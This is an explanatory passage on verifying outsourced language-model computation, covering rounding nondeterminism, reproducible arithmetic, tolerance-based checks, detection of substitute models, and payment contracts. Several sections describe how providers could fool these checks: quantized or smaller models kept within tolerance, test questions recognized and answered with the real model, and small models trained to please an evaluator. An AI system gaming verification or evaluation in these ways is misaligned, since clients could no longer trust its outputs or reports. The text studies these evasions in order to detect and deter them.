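Suppose Alice and Bob each have to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4 on machines that keep three significant digits. Alice adds from left to right. Her machine rounds 100.4 to 100, and does the same when she adds the second 0.4, so her answer is 100. Bob adds the two small numbers first and gets 0.8, and his machine rounds 100.8 to 101. Both have done all the work. A client who compares hashes cannot see that the answers are close, because any difference between them gives an unrelated hash.

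Real machines keep more digits, but a large language model performs billions of additions per token. A graphics card splits each long sum among many processors, and the order in which it combines the parts depends on the card, the software and how many other requests it is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which the model Qwen-3-235B ran on the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different texts, even though it always picked the most likely next token. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding error can change which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice.

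Most services also choose tokens partly at random, so correct outputs can differ. The client can remove this source of variation by supplying the random seed, as in the scheme of Belenkiy and colleagues, but a shared seed does not remove differences caused by rounding.

### Honest agents who pay fines

Suppose a client pays each of two agents 12 for a job that costs 10 to compute, re-runs the job if their answers differ, and fines an agent 40 if its answer does not match the re-run. Suppose also that two honest answers differ on a share *d* of jobs, and that the client's result matches each agent's answer in half of those cases. An honest agent then loses its reward and pays the fine on a share *d*/2 of jobs, so its average profit falls from 2 to 2 − 26*d*, which is zero when honest answers differ on one job in 13. If they differ more often, honest agents refuse the work, although computing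 would still earn them more than guessing.

If half of all jobs give a mismatch, each agent needs a reward of about 26.7 to break even. After fines, the two agents cost the client an average of 20 per job, but the client also re-runs half the jobs at 40 each. Its total cost averages 40 per job, the same as running every job itself. An owner of two agents can avoid the false fines by submitting one run twice, so honest agents with separate owners are likely to leave first.

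### Forcing every machine to add in the same order

Verde, whose dispute search for neural networks appeared earlier, requires honest agents' results to match to the last bit. Arun and colleagues achieve this with a library called RepOps, short for "reproducible operators". Each entry in the result of a matrix multiplication is a sum of products. RepOps lets a graphics card compute different entries at the same time, but it adds the products within each entry one after another in a fixed order. It also replaces functions such as exponentials and sines with versions that control the order of operations. With such a library, Alice and Bob would both get 100.

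The agents describe each training step as a graph of operations. Each node lists an operation, the nodes it is connected to, and hashes of its inputs and outputs. Once the search has found the first node on which the agents differ, the client can often settle the dispute without carrying out the operation. If the agents list different operations or connections, the client checks them against the model it specified. If they disagree about an input, the client checks whether that input appears in the agreed starting state or among the outputs of an earlier node. Someone has to carry out the operation only if the agents agree on everything except the output.

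The fixed order leaves some of a card's processors idle. The table shows the slowdowns that Arun and colleagues measured, and what an honest cost of 10 would become under each one if cost rises in proportion to time.

| Job | Graphics card | Extra time | Honest cost | Two agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B, inference | A100 (40 GB) | 58% | 15.8 | 31.6 |
| Llama-1B, training | A100 (40 GB) | 67% | 16.7 | 33.4 |
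| Llama-1B, training | T4 (16 GB) | 374% | 47.4 | 94.8 |
| Llama-8B, inference | A100 (80 GB) | 98% | 19.8 | 39.6 |
| Llama-8B, fine-tuning | A100 (80 GB) | 126% | 22.6 | 45.2 |
| DistilBERT, training | A100 (40 GB) | 312% | 41.2 | 82.4 |

Llama-1B slows down far more on the T4 than on the A100, which has more memory and bandwidth. On the 40 GB A100, DistilBERT, with 66 million parameters, slows down much more than Llama-1B, partly because small matrices have too few entries to use the card fully. For Llama-8B inference, hiring two agents costs almost exactly 40, the same as the client would spend doing the computation itself. If the client can collect a fine of 40 and duplicates only a fifth of its jobs, as Pham and colleagues propose, the cost falls to about 23.7.

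These figures compare RepOps with ordinary software that uses 32-bit numbers, the only number format the 2025 version supported. A client who would normally use faster 16-bit arithmetic loses more speed than the table shows. That version also guaranteed identical results only when each agent used a single card, but large models need many.

Other designs have different drawbacks. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh have the agent compute with extra digits, round the result, and record how it rounded the doubtful cases. According to Arun and colleagues, training then takes only 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, but a model with 1.5 billion parameters produces 18 MB of rounding records per step. They also report that the method fails if an error spreads beyond the extra digits. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) avoids the problem by using whole numbers, whose sum is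 the same in any order. The client then gets a slightly different model, because the converted matrix multiplications only approximate the originals.

Verde guarantees the right output if at least one agent is honest. It does not give agents a reason to be honest, because Arun and colleagues leave payments to future work. Kong and colleagues' payments would work with Verde, since RepOps restores the exact matches that their proof needs. The client would have to include the slowdown from RepOps in the cost *M*(*t*) that it pays for, or honest agents would lose money.

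Gensyn, the company behind Verde, uses it commercially. According to its *Verde Verification System In Production*, Verde and RepOps run in Judge, a product that lets outsiders verify the judgements of AI models. Ortega, Decker and Boneville describe a packaged version that gives each user a text and a receipt, which someone else can use to reproduce the run.

Gensyn suggests that a checker repeat one randomly chosen interval between two saved states, which avoids a second full training run. It recommends a penalty far above the reward. As with the random step checks of Monrose and colleagues, deterring an agent that is merely lazy doesn't require such a large penalty. The large penalty matters for an agent bribed to tamper with a single interval, because in a run of 20 intervals the check misses the tampering 19 times out of 20.

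### Accepting answers that are close enough

The client can accept any answer close to its own instead of forcing identical arithmetic. In the three-number sum, a tolerance of 1 lets both Alice and Bob pass. But it also passes an agent who saves effort by dropping everything after the decimal point, since 100 + 0 + 0 = 100 is within the tolerance.

Agents can similarly reduce the memory and computing a neural network needs by quantizing it, which means storing its numbers with fewer bits, for instance 4 instead of 16. The quantized model makes small errors throughout its computation, but if these stay within the tolerance, the agent keeps the savings.

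Suppose a test rejects honest answers with probability *φ* and the answers of a cheaper model with probability *β*. If the cheaper model saves the agent *s* and the client audits a share *λ* of answers, honesty pays at least as well if

*s* ≤ *λ*(*β* − *φ*)(*r* + *f*).

Suppose the reward is 10, the fine is 40, and a substitute model saves the agent 3 per answer. The substitute's answers fail the test 5 percent of the time, while honest answers fail 2 percent of the time. Even if the client audits every answer, the substitute increases the agent's expected loss from fines and forfeited rewards by only 0.03 × 50 = 1.5, which is less than the 3 it saves, so the agent uses it. A bigger audit budget would not deter the agent, because the test barely distinguishes the two models.

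*VeriLLM* bases its test on hidden states, the lists of numbers that one part of a model passes to the next. The agent commits to them, and checkers recompute them and compare the results. In one experiment, the model Qwen2.5-7B ran on an Apple M4 and an Nvidia RTX 5090. Of 3,584 values, 1,240 were identical, and only one differed in its exponent, the part of a floating-point number that sets its rough size. When the agent ran a compressed version instead, 29 values were identical and 596 differed in their exponents, about 17 percent of the total, compared with VeriLLM's limit of 5 percent.

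With its chosen limits, VeriLLM catches 99.85 percent of attacks and wrongly rejects 1.9 percent of honest runs. Raising the limit on exponent differences to 10 percent reduces the share of honest runs rejected to 1.4 percent but increases the share of attacks missed from 0.15 to 0.41 percent. When attacks were tested separately, VeriLLM caught more than 99.9 percent of runs that used an 8-bit model and every run that stopped early.

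A test this accurate would add little to the cost of the contracts described earlier. With a fine of 40, the client would have to audit about 20.4 percent of answers instead of 20 percent, and false alarms would cost an honest agent about 0.2 per job. But there is no evidence that the attackers in these tests chose their models to stay just within the limits, as an agent with money at stake would.

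VeriLLM's proof that honesty is an equilibrium avoids this difficulty by assuming that honest results almost always lie within a distance *ρ* of the ideal result and that dishonest ones almost never come within 3*ρ*. A substitute model whose results are close enough to tempt an agent violates the second condition. The proof also needs honest checkers to outnumber dishonest ones across the network. Its example payments, 6 for an accepted result and a charge of 2 for a rejected one, are not tied to the cost of computing. An agent with an honest cost of 10 would lose 4 by doing the work, even if its result were accepted, and only 2 by submitting a guess that was rejected.

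### What a tolerant check costs

Checking a language model's answer takes less computing than producing it. The model generates one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. A checker already has the whole text, so it can process all positions at once, which uses more of its graphics card's capacity.

VeriLLM's headline overhead is about 1 percent, but in its measurements the checkers' pass takes 33 of 1,372 milliseconds, or 2.4 percent. That is elapsed time, and several checkers work at once, so the network does more computing than the percentage suggests. According to Karvonen and colleagues, processing a text all at once gives three to five times the throughput. At four times, an audit in the running example would cost the client 10 instead of 40, and the total cost per job would fall from 18 to about 12.

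Another way to reduce the work of checking is to sample parts of a run. In *Statistical Proof of Execution (SPEX)* (Dallachiesa, Pitasi and colleagues, 2025), the agent enters a hash of every intermediate result in a Bloom filter, a compact table that shows whether an entry is probably present. The checker recomputes a random share *δ* of the results and looks them up. The checker therefore catches a single missing result with probability about *δ*, and its work rises in proportion to *δ*.

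SPEX handles rounding by giving each number several hashes. With a tolerance of 0.1, an agent that gets 2.34 takes the range from 2.24 to 2.44, multiplies it by 10 and hashes the whole numbers 22, 23 and 24. A checker that gets 2.42 hashes 23, 24 and 25, so the two results match because they share hashes. This method can also accept results that differ by more than the tolerance. For example, 2.30 gives 22 to 24 and 2.59 gives 24 to 26, so they match although they differ by 0.29.

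Dallachiesa and colleagues do not report measured detection rates, but approximate rates follow from the sampling rule. If an agent skips 50 of a run's 1,000 results and the checker samples 100, the agent escapes about one time in 200. This assumes the agent's invented results fall outside the tolerance, so a good approximation could pass every time. The design also assumes an honest checker. An agent that computes everything and then changes the final answer still produces a correct filter, so the checker must also recompute the whole output on a share *δ* of jobs.

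### Settling disputes within a tolerance

An ordinary dispute search fails when honest results differ slightly, because it stops at the first harmless rounding difference. In *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025), the challenger instead points to the first part of the computation whose output differs by more than the tolerance. The agent splits that part into smaller ones, and the two repeat these steps until one operation remains.

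TAO has two tolerances for that operation. One is the largest rounding error the floating-point standard permits, which anyone can calculate. The other comes from running the model on several graphics cards and recording how much the results vary. For language models, the measured tolerance is 100 to 1,000 times tighter.

The choice between the calculated and measured limits matters when someone tries to exploit the tolerance. Yao and colleagues searched for small changes inside the network that would alter its output without exceeding the tolerance. On the model Qwen3-8B, up to 2.4 percent of attempts succeeded against the calculated limit, but none succeeded against the measured limit, even when they made it three times looser. Honest runs caused no false alarms. Recording the information needed to resolve a dispute slowed the model by about 0.3 percent.

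The calculated limit always accepts honest work done on hardware that follows the standard. Applying the measured limit requires a vote by a small committee, and Yao and colleagues assume that most of its members are honest. They also assume that someone with about as much computing power as the agent is checking, so the problem of paying checkers remains.

### Spotting a substitute model from its text

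Hidden states cannot show how the agent chose its tokens. A lazy agent can have a small model write the answer, then run the large model over the finished text once to get genuine hidden states. If the small model costs 1 and the single pass costs 2.5, the agent saves 6.5 of the 10 that honest computation would cost. VeriLLM counters this by also checking that the large model would have chosen the same tokens, which works if the choice follows a fixed rule.

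Karvonen and colleagues extend this check to random choices. Most serving software gives each possible token a score, adds random noise generated from a seed, and picks the token with the highest total. If the client sets the seed, it can recompute the totals and measure how far the agent's token is below the highest. More than 98 percent of an honest agent's tokens match the client's, and the rest have only slightly lower totals. A few hundred tokens are enough to distinguish a 4-bit model from the original almost perfectly, and the agent does no extra work.

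The check weakens as the client accepts more kinds of hardware. For the model Qwen3-30B-A3B, outputs from honest runs on two types of graphics card differed enough to hide a small change in the randomness setting. A client can reduce this problem by calibrating the check separately for each type of card, if the agent truthfully reports which one it uses.

A provider can fail a test without intending to cheat. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison of companies serving the model Kimi K2, in which the model's tool use at some companies was only 61 to 72 percent similar to that of a reference version. In the same year, a bug at Anthropic kept its models from choosing the most likely tokens and went undetected for weeks. A contract with heavy fines would have treated such a bug like fraud. Such fines give providers a reason to test their own systems, but they also lead honest providers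 to charge more.

Users of commercial services usually cannot set the seed or see hidden states. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider could sell Llama-3.1-405B but secretly run the 70B version. The provider could evade detection by recognizing test questions and answering them with the 405B model, or by using the 70B model for only some requests.

*API-TAIL* (2026) tests for such partial substitution using only the text of the answers. Honest providers run the same model with different settings, so the test looks for individual answers that would be unusual under any of those settings. Across 26 honest services, its false alarm rate was at most 6.9 percent. When a provider replaced a tenth of its answers, the test detected the substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 test conditions.

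Suppose a provider saves an amount *S* between two audits by replacing a tenth of its answers. At those rates, a penalty of about 1.6*S* is enough to deter it. An honest provider with the highest false-alarm rate would then lose 0.11*S* per audit on average, and the client would have to raise the provider's pay by that amount.

### Agents who want their errors accepted

*Game of Coding* (Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali, 2026) studies how much error a client should tolerate from agents who earn nothing if the client rejects their work. The client wants to know a number. Honest agents report it with an error of at most *Δ*, while a dishonest agent can report anything. If the highest and lowest reports differ by no more than *ηΔ*, the client accepts the reports and uses the midpoint of those two as its estimate.

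Two honest reports never differ by more than 2*Δ*, so *η* = 2 is large enough to accept them both. However, a dishonest agent can then cause many rejections by reporting a value slightly outside the limit, which leaves the client without an answer. A larger *η* gives the client an answer more often but allows more error. The client announces *η* first and the dishonest agent responds, so this is a Stackelberg (leader-follower) game.

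To solve the game, Akbari Nodehi and colleagues first calculate, for each probability of acceptance, the largest average squared error that the dishonest agent can cause. This gives one curve for each *η*, and the curve doesn't depend on what either side wants. The dishonest agent picks the point it likes best on the curve, and the client picks the *η* that leads the agent to the point the client likes best.

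In the main example, one agent is honest, one is dishonest and *Δ* is 1. The client's utility is 25 times the probability of acceptance minus the average squared error. The dishonest agent wants both error and acceptance. In equilibrium, the client sets *η* at 6.75, and the dishonest agent reports a number about 6.1 above or below the truth, choosing the direction at random. The client accepts 80.7 percent of the time with an average squared error of 10.07, for a utility of about 10.1. With *η* = 2, the client would accept only 37 percent of the time with an average squared error of 2.10, for a utility of about 7.2.

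The client therefore gets more answers, but poor ones. The typical error is about 3.2, more than three times the worst error an honest agent can make. The client tolerates this because it values an answer highly and cannot tell which agent is honest. In another example, where the client cares much less about getting an answer and the dishonest agent hardly minds rejection, the client never accepts any answer.

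Extra identities do not help the dishonest agent, because only the highest and lowest reports count, and supplying both would tend to move the midpoint closer to the truth. However, the client must know what the dishonest agent wants, or learn it by trying different values of *η* over many rounds. The learning method assumes that the agent never misleads the client now for later gain.

The model leaves out computing costs and assumes that at least one agent is honest. If every agent reported zero without doing any work, the reports would match and the client would accept them. If the client pays only for accepted reports, an agent whose honest work costs 10 needs about 12.4 per accepted report in the main example, and 27 under the strict rule, for that work to be worthwhile.

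### Paying for quality

Two good summaries or essays may have hardly a sentence in common, so closeness to a reference answer is a poor measure of quality. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) instead proposes paying the agent based on a quality score from an automatic evaluator, such as a test suite for code or another language model for prose. The payment depends only on the score and is never negative, so the agent needs no deposit.

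Suppose a large model costs the agent 10 per answer and passes the client's test 60 percent of the time, while a small one costs 4 and passes 40 percent of the time. If the client pays *p* for a pass and nothing for a failure, the agent earns an average of 0.6*p* − 10 per answer with the large model and 0.4*p* − 4 with the small one. The large model is at least as profitable once *p* reaches 30. At that price the client pays 18 per answer on average, without fines or re-runs. If the small model passed 55 percent of the time, *p* would have to reach 120, and the client would pay 72 on average.

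Saig and colleagues prove that the best contracts correspond to the best statistical tests for telling the models apart. The client needs to know only an upper limit *b* on how much the agent can save by using a cheaper model. Let *FP* be the probability that the test mistakes a cheaper model for the large one, *FN* the probability of the opposite mistake, and *TP* = 1 − *FN*. The smallest possible maximum payment is *b*/(1 − *FP* − *FN*), and the smallest possible average payment is *b*/(1 − *FP*/*TP*). Each formula uses the error rates of the test that is best for that purpose, applied to the cheaper model that is hardest to tell from the large one. In the example, *b* is 6 and both error rates are 40 percent, which gives 30 and 18 again. A client who knew only that the saving was at most 10 would have to pay 50 per pass, or 30 on average.

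They calculated such contracts for versions of Llama 2 and CodeLlama with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using published test scores and costs estimated from energy use. For code, not knowing the exact costs raised the payment by about 15 percent. The easier of two sets of programming problems needed the higher payment, because the small models did nearly as well on it as the large one. For conversation, with GPT-4 scoring answers from 1 to 10, the contract with the lowest maximum payment gave nothing for the worst score, a fixed sum for most others and a larger one for the best. Uncertainty about costs raised this maximum from 6.16 to 6.63 dollars per million tokens. The paper gives the increase as 1.7 percent, but these figures imply 7.6 percent.

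No real provider responded to these contracts, so the experiments show what the payments would be but not how agents would behave. The theorem also assumes that both sides know how often each available model earns each score. If an agent trained a small model to score well with the evaluator, the client's calculation would not include that option.

Judging many answers together makes the models easier to tell apart but makes partial substitution profitable again. Suppose the client pays 1,017 for a batch of 100 answers if at least 50 pass, and nothing otherwise. An honest agent succeeds 98.3 percent of the time and breaks even, while one that uses only the small model loses heavily. But an agent that uses the small model for ten answers saves 60 and lowers its expected payment by only about 25. Paying for each pass separately avoids this, because each substitution then lowers the expected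 payment by the same amount. Later work, such as *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, also judges providers on evidence from many answers.

Some tasks have no agreed score either, such as choosing the best software library for a project. In *Operator* (Shi and Joo, 2025), the agent puts down a deposit, and anyone can dispute the result before independent judges, whose rulings can also be disputed. A challenge is worthwhile if the deposit multiplied by the probability of an error exceeds the cost of the challenge. With a deposit of 40 and a cost of 10, people look for errors only if they expect at least a quarter of results to be wrong, which matches the rate of cheating in the earlier game with an unpaid checker. Shi and Joo suggest subsidizing challengers when errors are rare. They report no experiments, and their argument requires that somebody can demonstrate each error at a limited cost,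 which is hardest for tasks where people disagree about what a good answer is.
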